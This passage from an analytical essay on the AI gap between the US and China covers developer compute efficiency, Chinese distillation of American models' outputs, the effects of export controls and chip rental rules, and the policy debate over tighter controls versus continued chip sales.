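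The study also estimates that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. All the major developers do better than the small ones, so DeepSeek's figure does not suggest exceptional efficiency. Two models from the same company can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40, so a single impressive model like V3 is weak evidence about its developer. However, the data end before V4, and MMLU-Pro doesn't test long context or agents.

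### How much of the efficiency comes from American models

Microsoft probably scored high because its small Phi models learned partly from text that OpenAI's models had written. Training a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model is called distillation. It makes a developer look efficient because the usual estimate of training compute counts only the student's training, not the compute used by the teacher's developer. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models when it estimates efficiency.

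The same problem affects any judgement of Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on American models' answers is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it as often as it likes. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) includes the interview and presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents.

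Several of the cases are academic and fairly small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

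American companies allege much larger operations. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot AI, and OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The US government also accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation that month.

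If each of the 23 million answers had 2,000 tokens, they would add up to 46 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, so distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training. At $50 per million output tokens, Anthropic's price for Fable 5, the answers would cost about $2.3 million and give a developer worked examples of the skills that are hardest to train. A recording of a strong agent finishing a long task shows the student model which steps lead to success. Without it, the student would have to discover those steps through many long, compute-intensive attempts. Distillation could therefore save the most compute in reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a shortage of chips is hard to work around.

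Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disputed this and called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

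The official's claim may well be right about agent skills, but it is hard to reconcile with the published designs. DeepSeek could not have learned how to shrink V4's cache from American models, whose developers don't disclose such details.

The American companies have since made their models harder to copy. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of these new safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new US rule on renting chips took effect only in November, so it can hardly have caused the original delay.

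Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size, but GLM-5.4 trails OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. It had not responded to Reuters when the story appeared. The switch suggests that safeguards at one or two companies mostly push distillation elsewhere, as long as other strong models are easy to copy. There is also a market in other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that buying these is much harder to prevent than direct extraction, which may be simple enough to stop.

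Distillation also limits how far a developer can catch up. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A student model that learns mostly from released American models will usually trail them by at least the time it takes to collect and train on their answers.

### Why the effect of export controls is hard to isolate

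Chinese models trail and Chinese developers lack chips, but that doesn't show how much of the lag, if any, export controls caused. Measuring their effect would require knowing how the same companies would have done without controls, and there is no comparable country to compare with China.

The export controls have never been tight enough to test cleanly whether cost-efficient training narrows the gap. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If so, the strongest Chinese model of the summer shows what a developer can do when it gets around the controls by renting chips abroad, which was legal at the time. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that complied with the first export rule, and Huawei is still using up its stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory. A new restriction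 may therefore take two or three years to affect models.

The difference in spending would have produced a gap even without the controls. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. That ratio of about 9 is larger than the sevenfold gap in installed computing power, though another estimate puts Chinese investment at $98 billion, which would lower the ratio to less than 4. The two causes also overlap, because the controls reduce what Chinese companies can usefully spend. China's many good engineers would have narrowed the gap by improving its models with or without the controls.

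Beijing has held back chips that Washington was willing to sell, which would tend to widen China's lag behind the US. The chip shortage may also have pushed Chinese developers towards designs that now save them money, which would tend to narrow it. The measured lag, about seven months on average since 2023, reflects only the net effect. It could mean that the export controls had little effect, or that Chinese developers would have caught up without them.

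The rental rule of November 2026 comes closest to an experiment. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. If each model is equally far behind at release, doubling the interval adds three months to the average lag and six months to the lag just before the next release.

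This is a worst case from unnamed sources, and the company is already looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers. The stronger safeguards against distillation also came that autumn, and Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments in the same month, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be difficult to say which of the three was responsible.

### Tighter controls or continued sales

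The dispute over American policy is largely about whether a lead in computing power lasts. Rhodium Group describes two camps, one of which includes Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls. They believe that the United States has a limited time to use its lead. They expect AI systems to take over more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Extra computing power would then speed up the research itself, and a lead of a few months could grow much larger. Anthropic also wants limits on how fast frontier AI develops, and Rhodium points out that the United States can accept a slowdown only if China slows down too.

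Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in normal development. They argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones.

The research on efficiency gives some support to the first camp. If frontier performance depends mostly on compute, and if rivals soon copy published methods, then a shortage of chips delays Chinese developers, and better engineering only partly makes up for the delay. The support is weaker on the question of how long a given restriction keeps working. *The Closing Window* argues that any threshold based on training compute has to fall as algorithms improve. A rented cluster at the new rule's limit could pre-train V3 in about 146 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could train a model of the same quality in 49 days after one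 year and 16 days after two. The limit would still hold back the newest flagship models, but it would no longer stop anyone from matching the abilities of models from 2024 or 2025.

Huang's prediction about self-reliance is also partly coming true. Constantin reports that Z.ai has switched on part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and strengthen Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

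However, Huawei has had strong incentives to replace American chips for years, and HBM supply still limits its output. For the next year or two, tighter controls will probably hurt Chinese developers more than the push towards domestic chips helps them. After that, the balance depends on how fast Chinese memory production grows.

Most forecasts from late 2026 point to a wider gap. CNBC reported in November that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the difference between the leading American and Chinese models through 2027, according to Tao. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both measures as attacks on tactics Chinese developers have long relied on. Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double the gap in computing power in 2027. By the earlier rule of thumb, a twofold change in effective compute corresponds to between three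 and four months.

Not all Chinese analysts dispute the forecast. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications expert, told Tao that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. He also said that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck for Chinese factories. But he thinks China can match or outdo the United States at making practical AI affordable. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many of the tasks involved in running existing models.

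From the American side, Luong makes the related argument that cheap open models let Chinese factories and logistics companies use AI widely, which produces industrial data that American developers can't easily obtain. The export controls target training and do little to prevent this use, because efficient models need fewer advanced chips to run. On this view, DeepSeek's savings matter more for putting a good enough model into as many workplaces as possible than for catching up with the strongest American models.
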